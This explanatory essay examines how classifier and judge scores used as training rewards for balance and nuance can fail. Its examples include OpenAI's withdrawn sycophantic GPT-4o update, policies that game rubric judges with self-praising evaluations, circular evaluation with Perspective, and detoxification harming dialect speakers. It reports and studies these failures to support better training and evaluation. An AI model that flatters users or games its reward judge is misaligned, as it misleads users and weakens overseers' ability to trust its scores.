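For the open prompts, a sentiment judge compares the answer with two samples, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. It rates where the answer falls between them and, separately, whether the answer reaches a real conclusion. The reward is the product of the points for these two ratings:

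| | No evaluation (0 points) | Vague conclusion (1 point) | Real conclusion (3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4 points) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted (2 points) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted (1 point) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The researchers multiplied the points, so a balanced answer with no evaluation earns 0. If they had added the points, it would have earned 4, the same as a strongly slanted answer with a real conclusion. With multiplication, the vague answer about voter ID ("it is important to weigh all sides") could earn at most 4, while an equally balanced answer with a real conclusion would earn 12.

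#### Why one reward is not enough

According to Phan and colleagues, training only on balance encourages hedging and refusal, since two empty answers are perfectly balanced. A model trained only on helpfulness argues whatever case the user requests, but it can still use harsher language or demand stronger proof on one side.

This reasoning is plausible, but the paper gives no table of results for models trained on one reward alone. The nearest evidence comes from instructions instead of training. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Those instructions include ending persuasive pieces with opposing views, which the helpfulness judge can mark down as hedging, so some of the fall may reflect different assumptions about what users want.

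#### Results

The test used 50 pairs of topics and 1,000 pairs of requests. Sentiment consistency measures how similarly a model frames the two topics, and helpfulness consistency measures how fully it carries out each request.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
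| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 did the final scoring. The trained model also came first under three other judges. Even the strictest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave it 45.2% and 87.1%, up from 20.6% and 32.2% before training. Qwen is therefore unlikely to have learned only the quirks of Gemini's scoring.

It is less clear that readers would see the trained model as more balanced. All of these judges are language models, and the sentiment judges in training and testing used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques. A model could score well by avoiding those techniques and still be slanted in ways the list omits. Anthropic's even-handedness test is better evidence because it uses different prompts and criteria, although a language model graded it too. On that test, the model's result rose from 82% to 98% after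 training, and refusals fell from 4% to zero.

One technique on the list is "weaponized nuance", calling an issue complex only when a clear conclusion would be inconvenient. For example, a model might call the evidence on voter fraud complicated but state flatly that ID laws keep people from voting. A classifier that rewarded any mention of complexity would give that answer a higher score.

#### A midpoint between two machine-written samples

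Gemini also wrote the left-wing and right-wing samples, under instructions to play a secret activist who appears neutral. What counts as balanced therefore depends on how slanted Gemini made each set. If the left-wing samples were twice as slanted as the right-wing ones, the midpoint would lean left, and so would the trained model.

The researchers used another language model to check whether the samples in each pair were different enough to use. It accepted 97.6% of Gemini's pairs, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. This check can catch a model that refuses to write from one side's perspective, but it doesn't establish that the two samples are equally far from the centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any asymmetry, and suggest that using samples written and labelled by people might help.

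The reward also reflects a particular view of balance. It gives higher scores to answers that reach a verdict, whereas OpenAI's checklist counts it as a fault when a model states political opinions as its own. A developer who shared OpenAI's view would need a different reward.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product was a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

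OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its account of the causes an early assessment and did not publish experiments that separate their effects, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

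Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

Those signals included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, flattery raises both the reward and the test result, so the test cannot reveal the problem. Similarly, a developer who trained on a nuance score and then checked the model with a similar classifier would miss the flaws that the two classifiers share. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

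### Training on rubrics

A model can exploit a rubric even if it has many criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) divided rubrics into sub-dimensions and found that some sub-dimension scores systematically fell during training as the total rose. One cause was imbalance between criteria. For example, if a nuance rubric has five criteria about mentioning different views and one about answering the question, a model can raise its total by adding views even if it stops answering the question. The other cause was that rubrics left out some qualities altogether, so neglecting them did not lower the score.

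One remedy for imbalance between dimensions compares answers within each dimension separately, so that a dimension with many criteria does not dominate. It led to more stable improvement in tests on chat, science and medicine. It is less certain to work for nuance, because raters and classifiers may have trouble telling the dimensions apart.

Policies also learn to exploit the judge that applies the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the checker. A policy rewarded for balance might similarly end each answer by stating that it has considered all sides fairly.

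*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect such behaviour. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers to prompts unlike those in training. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The paper notes that a fixed bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount, so it could not make the two scores move in opposite directions.

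A judge that marks every answer 5 points too high does not change how the answers rank. A preference for length has a larger effect as answers get longer, so if both judges share it, both scores will rise while quality falls. Divergence between the scores is therefore good evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence that there is none.

### Defences

#### Using several judges

Averaging several judges helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose four judges' scores each correlate at 0.6 with true nuance. If their errors are unrelated, their average score correlates at 0.83. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the correlation is only 0.69, and adding more such judges could not raise it above 0.73. Language-model judges often share a preference for long answers, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study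 by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

It may be better to choose judges with opposite weaknesses, as Phan and colleagues did. But a developer has to know the likely failure in advance to choose such a pair, and the model could still raise its score through something that appeals to both judges, such as a confident tone.

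*Rubric Dropout* varies the criteria by leaving out a random subset at each training step, so the policy never trains on one fixed target for long. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. Neither method removes a bias that affects how the judge applies every criterion.

#### Aiming for a range

Rewarding the highest possible score makes sense only if more of the measured quality is always better. A developer could instead give full reward to any answer with a nuance score in a set range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, if readers find that good answers usually score there. The vague voter ID answer that scores 0.9 would then lose its advantage. Phan and colleagues use a similar idea for political slant, where the reward peaks in the middle of the scale.

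A target range suits qualities that an answer can have too much of, such as caveats. But the right range depends on the prompt, and a range cannot make an invalid score valid, because a vague answer that scores within the range still gets the full reward.

#### Stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty worked much like early stopping. For a given distance from the starting model, a stronger penalty did not produce better answers, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

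The reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop training. They need to measure quality separately and repeatedly during training. Stopping at the best point still leaves some of the unwanted change. In the length example, answers at that point are already 3.8 standard deviations longer than before training.

#### Collecting fresh human ratings

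Developers can pause training, ask people to rate the new policy's answers, and update the reward model before continuing. If the policy has begun to pad its answers, raters can mark the padding down and the new reward model can learn from this. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into $k$ such rounds would raise the final quality by:

$$b\,d\,\log k$$

Their formula predicts that, with $b = 0.1$ and $d = 5$, four rounds would give a result about 0.7 standard deviations better than one. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, and they did not test the prediction. Fresh ratings would not reduce the ordinary noise that makes selection less effective than it looks. People who want to evade a classifier also adapt their wording to it, so classifiers of human text need fresh labels too.

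Collecting fresh human ratings of the policy's answers is probably the most useful of the defences, because it supplies evidence about the text the policy now writes. But its usefulness depends on who gives the ratings and what they are asked. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings were also fresh human feedback on a model's own answers, and they probably contributed to the sycophancy. Raters who apply a written definition, and who know that the policy may be padding or flattering, should be harder to mislead than users who only say whether they liked an answer.

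#### Telling the model how the evaluator errs

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, which keeps the flawed feedback but attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, the developer asks the model to answer as if a better evaluator were scoring the answer. They hope the model will link its bad habits to the flawed evaluators and drop them when the description changes.

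In their political experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on articles with progressive or conservative slants. One version was trained with a correct label for each article's slant, such as "strong progressive", and then tested with the label "unbiased". It scored 64.8% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, compared with 49.8% for a version trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The correct labels helped, but the score was still well below the original model's 82%. The researchers trained these models to imitate sample texts and did not use reinforcement learning.

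A second experiment did use reinforcement learning. A Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, and the reward sometimes favoured agreeing with a wrong answer. The researchers gave the model labels describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When they then described a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a version trained without labels. Results varied widely across the nine runs: six worked well, and three stayed sycophantic.

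In both experiments, the researchers had created the flaw themselves, so they could describe it accurately. A developer could label a nuance classifier's feedback as coming from an evaluator that favours long answers, but only after discovering this bias. The method might reduce the effect of known errors, but it does little about errors that nobody has noticed.

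## What follows when one measure supervises text at scale

An error in a classifier's score is harder to find when a developer uses that score for several jobs. Suppose that 2% of the harmless documents in a web collection are in a minority dialect, and that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 20% of these but only 5% of the harmless documents in standard English. The table shows what happens to the dialect when a training process uses this classifier at every stage.

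| Stage | Effect of the error | Dialect's share of harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | None yet | 2.0% |
| Filtering | Removes 20% of harmless dialect documents and 5% of the others | 1.7% |
| Labelling | A reward model trained on the classifier's scores learns to mark the dialect down by 0.15 | 1.7% |
| Reward | Ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$ makes dialect answers 4.5 times rarer relative to the others | 0.4% |

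The developer then grades the trained model with the same classifier. If the classifier still flags 20% of harmless dialect text and 5% of other harmless text, its false alarms fall from 5.3% to 5.1% of harmless text. This apparent improvement comes entirely from the dialect becoming rarer. Dialect speakers would probably notice the loss if anyone asked them to try the model.

### Perspective at every stage

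Perspective has been used for all of these purposes. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 mainly compared other classifiers with it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. The findings of the 140 papers (58%) that used it for evaluation, measurement or filtering therefore depended on its scores being right.

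These categories are approximate. One researcher assigned them by hand, and a language model used as a check gave the same category 80% of the time. The counts also leave out unpublished commercial use. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*).

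Researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and give as one example DExperts, a method for steering a model away from toxic text. On such a test, a model that copies Perspective's mistakes scores better than one that corrects them.

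Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on which papers used the tool and at which stage, but they did not measure how much this loop amplified errors. Human checks can break the loop, as they did in DeepMind's detoxification study, where raters found most of the remaining high-scoring text harmless.

### What detoxification did to minority dialects

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the damage to dialects directly. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two steered it as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on labelled comments that Jigsaw had released.

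Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. One study found that PPLM, a steering method, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in English associated with white users, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-associated English. Under a strong setting of GeDi, the other steering method, it was almost 400 times as high. That ratio depends heavily on the setting, so it is better evidence that stronger detoxification widens the gap than it is of the gap's usual size.

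Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with the original model's. All the methods reduced toxicity but made the writing worse, especially for prompts in African American English. When judging which continuation stayed on topic, the crowdworkers chose GeDi's half as often for these prompts as for the others. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect might have to switch to standard English to get useful answers.

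The study may even understate the harm, because the researchers selected the harmless tweets with Perspective, a tool with biases similar to those in the toxicity labels they were studying. Any harmless dialect tweet that Perspective wrongly scored as toxic could have dropped out of the test.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current models presumably handle both dialects far better, but developers still filter training data automatically. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open training datasets often underrepresent and misrepresent African American English. It also cites a 2021 finding that the banned-word list used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, disproportionately removed text in that dialect.

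Filters named for quality can also miss text that developers expect them to remove. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a quality filter removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. Deleting 45% of sentences at random would have left about 55% of the harmful ones, so the filter was worse than chance at removing what the other filters defined as harmful. The same study found a 77% overlap between Perspective and a simpler classifier, so a developer who switched between them might still remove much of the same text, including text flagged by mistake.

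### A lean too small to see

Speakers of a dialect can notice when a model handles it badly, but a slight political lean may go unnoticed. Suppose a model answers a billion questions on which it could reasonably give either side the last word, and it gives it to one side 51% of the time. Each answer looks normal, because a balanced model would write it almost as often. But one side gets the last word 510 million times and the other 490 million, whereas chance alone would usually leave both counts within about 32,000 of 500 million.

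A developer can test for such a lean, but a small test will probably miss it. With 1,350 answers, one for each pair in Anthropic's test, the standard error would be 1.4 percentage points. Detecting the lean with 80% probability would take about 20,000 answers. A language-model judge could grade that many cheaply, but it might have the same lean.

Newspapers lean too, often by much more than one point. But if 1,000 newspapers each wrote a million of these answers, with independent leans of about one point, most of the leans would cancel out, and the average would typically be off by 0.03 points, or about 300,000 answers instead of 10 million. Real newspapers copy each other and compete for similar readers, so their leans would cancel less fully.

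This arithmetic gives the number of slanted answers but doesn't measure how many people change their minds. Few people will change their view of voter ID because an answer ended with one side's argument, and most also hear about the issue elsewhere. The total effect on opinion could be small even when the number of slanted answers is huge.

### Whether writing and opinions become more uniform

A shared score could also narrow the range of what models write. Suppose a model has ten equally common ways of answering a question, and one of them scores 0.2 higher than the rest. Ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise its share from 10% to 45%. If five companies trained similar models on the same score, all five models would give the same kind of answer more often.

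Several experiments have found that help from a language model can make people's writing more alike. In 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He reported that essays people wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, were more alike than essays written without help. Help from the GPT-3 base model didn't have this effect, which suggests that the feedback training mattered. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had been given ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

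In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha reported that AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants towards American styles. The same year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. For example, many described time as a river when asked for a metaphor about it. Having models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee variety. Stray and colleagues also cite research showing that models' default answers cover too little of the range of possible responses.

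Other results point the opposite way. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in an experiment with more than 800 people, seeing many AI-generated ideas increased the variety of the group's ideas. Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett argued the same year that part of the apparent loss of variety after training comes from longer answers, which combine material that the original model would have spread over several answers. If everyone who asks about voter ID gets the same two-sided answer, each reader still sees more views than in a randomly chosen blunt one.

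There is less evidence about opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with an opinionated AI assistant moved towards its position in a survey afterwards. Such a shift does not necessarily make opinions more uniform, because if everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction, people disagree as much as before. These studies show that uniformity is a reasonable worry, but none of them trained a model on a nuance or balance score, so they do not show how much such a score would increase it.

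### Who chooses the definitions

If many models share a lean, who defined balance for them matters a great deal. Often a company did, as with OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's list of traits. Some newer classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, take their definition from a prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this shifts the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked classifier versions.

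Governments can also influence definitions through what they buy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out in full. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
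- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them.

The order names only one dogma, DEI. Its description of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also "concepts like critical race theory", unconscious bias and systemic racism. A rater could not easily tell from this description whether an answer citing research on how voter ID laws affect Black voters is truthful or ideological. Many people would also reject a definition of neutrality that singles out one side's ideas.

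The order is milder than its title suggests. It covers only what the government buys, and it lets companies meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) or evaluations. But a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may change it for both. Stray and colleagues report that companies have responded to the order by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.

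#### How agencies put the order into practice

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using pairs of political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

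OMB set no passing score and chose no particular test. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor could report whichever measure of balance best suited its model. But this looseness also has an advantage, because a compulsory test would have forced every vendor to adopt one contested definition of balance.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. The law firm Baker Botts objected that a draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure, and that the government would test models with undisclosed benchmarks. The government might also count companies' programmes to test for demographic bias, which some state laws increasingly require, as ideological. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia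 were among the companies that objected to a revised draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

GSA issued a weaker version in autumn 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this version drops the ban on building in partisan judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still run automated assessments for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time.

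In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the changes in the final version and says they show how unworkable the original requirement was. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could call content "ideological" as a pretext for rejecting a company.

GSA's clause became mandatory for its new contracts on 19 October 2026, although formal rulemaking continues. The next day, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates and told its buyers that complying with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order thus remains in force, but agencies apply it with different wording.

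An automated test for "ideological content" would be a classifier for a value-laden quality that nobody has defined. The government could publish the definition, the grading method and a sample of labelled answers so that outsiders can check the test's validity, and keep the remaining prompts secret so that vendors cannot train on them.

### When the provider leaves

Dependence on one provider also creates the risk that the provider will end the service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw's stated reasons are advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool and its wish to work on new problems. It will not directly help users move to another service.

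Perspective was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and had Google's backing. Once benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts relied on it, researchers who wanted comparable results had to use it too, even if a better classifier existed. After Perspective closes, a developer who used it to filter last year's training data cannot apply the same filter to next year's.

The archive of scores that Hartmann and colleagues released will help with old datasets, but it covers only Perspective's six main attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. It lacks scores for nuance, reasoning and the other bridging attributes, so researchers re-examining those will need scores that somebody else saved.

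#### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to own the next instrument, and they set ten requirements for it.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind each result, with a fixed version that others can cite |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before |
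| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate validation for each language |
| Independence | No control by a company, and no tool that both labels training data and grades the resulting models |
| Transparency | Model, training data and labelling instructions open to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Definitions made with affected communities, with their disagreements preserved |
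| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and corrections |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that no single one can end the service |

They consider dependence on context specific to abusive language, but context matters for nuance too. "The polls close at eight" can be a good or useless answer depending on the question about voting, and a classifier given only the answer cannot determine which it is.

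The independence requirement addresses circular evaluation most directly. A company that rewards its model for even-handedness should evaluate it with a different measure from the one used as the reward. Openness can make this harder, because companies can use any publicly available grader in training.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier both has a fixed version and clearly states what it measures. They think the main obstacle is that researchers get little credit for maintaining such tools. Meta set a precedent for saving one in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, its platform for testing models, to the non-profit MLCommons. But the proposal has no budget and would require collecting more personal data about the people who write, receive and label abusive comments.

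### The case for an explicit score

Many of Perspective's faults are known partly because it was open to inspection. Jigsaw published data, documentation and tests of its own biases, and outsiders could send it any sentence. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than closed competitors, which nobody can inspect in the same way.

Developers who give up explicit scores still depend on value judgements. They may instead rely on raters who pick the answer they prefer, and if those raters quietly favour one party, critics have no written definition to object to. The thumbs ratings behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update were preferences of this kind. A published score also lets a developer correct an error for everyone at once. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had added harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" and "Muslim" to its training data so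 that the classifier would stop treating the words themselves as toxic.

This is a strong argument for writing definitions down, though the contrast is overstated. Researchers can audit preferences to some extent by asking raters the same question twice or checking which words raise a reward model's scores. A full audit also requires more than a published score. Outsiders could show that Perspective scored some dialects too high, but they could not establish why without records of who labelled the comments and under what instructions.

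### One standard or several

A single shared standard makes models comparable and gives critics one measure to scrutinize. When there are several standards, companies can choose the one that makes their model look best. If five tests of balance are equally valid and their errors are independent, the best of a model's five results will on average be about 1.2 standard errors too high.

Competing standards, like several judges, help mainly when their errors differ. If five scores each leaned by about one point, independently of one another, their average would typically lean by about 0.45 points. Disagreements between the scores would also show people where to look for mistakes.

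Stray and colleagues argue for a source that both sides trust. Their argument supports having some widely trusted models, but it doesn't require every company to train on the same measure. Hartmann and colleagues propose several instruments under shared governance, each for a specific construct. There could then be separate tests of equal treatment and viewpoint coverage, without a dispute over which one should be called "balance".

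Sharing standards probably makes more sense for grading models than for training them. If every company reports results on the same fixed set of human-labelled answers, buyers can compare models, and a flaw in the set distorts the published results. A flaw in a score that every company trains on changes what all the models write, and leaves no differently trained model to compare them with.
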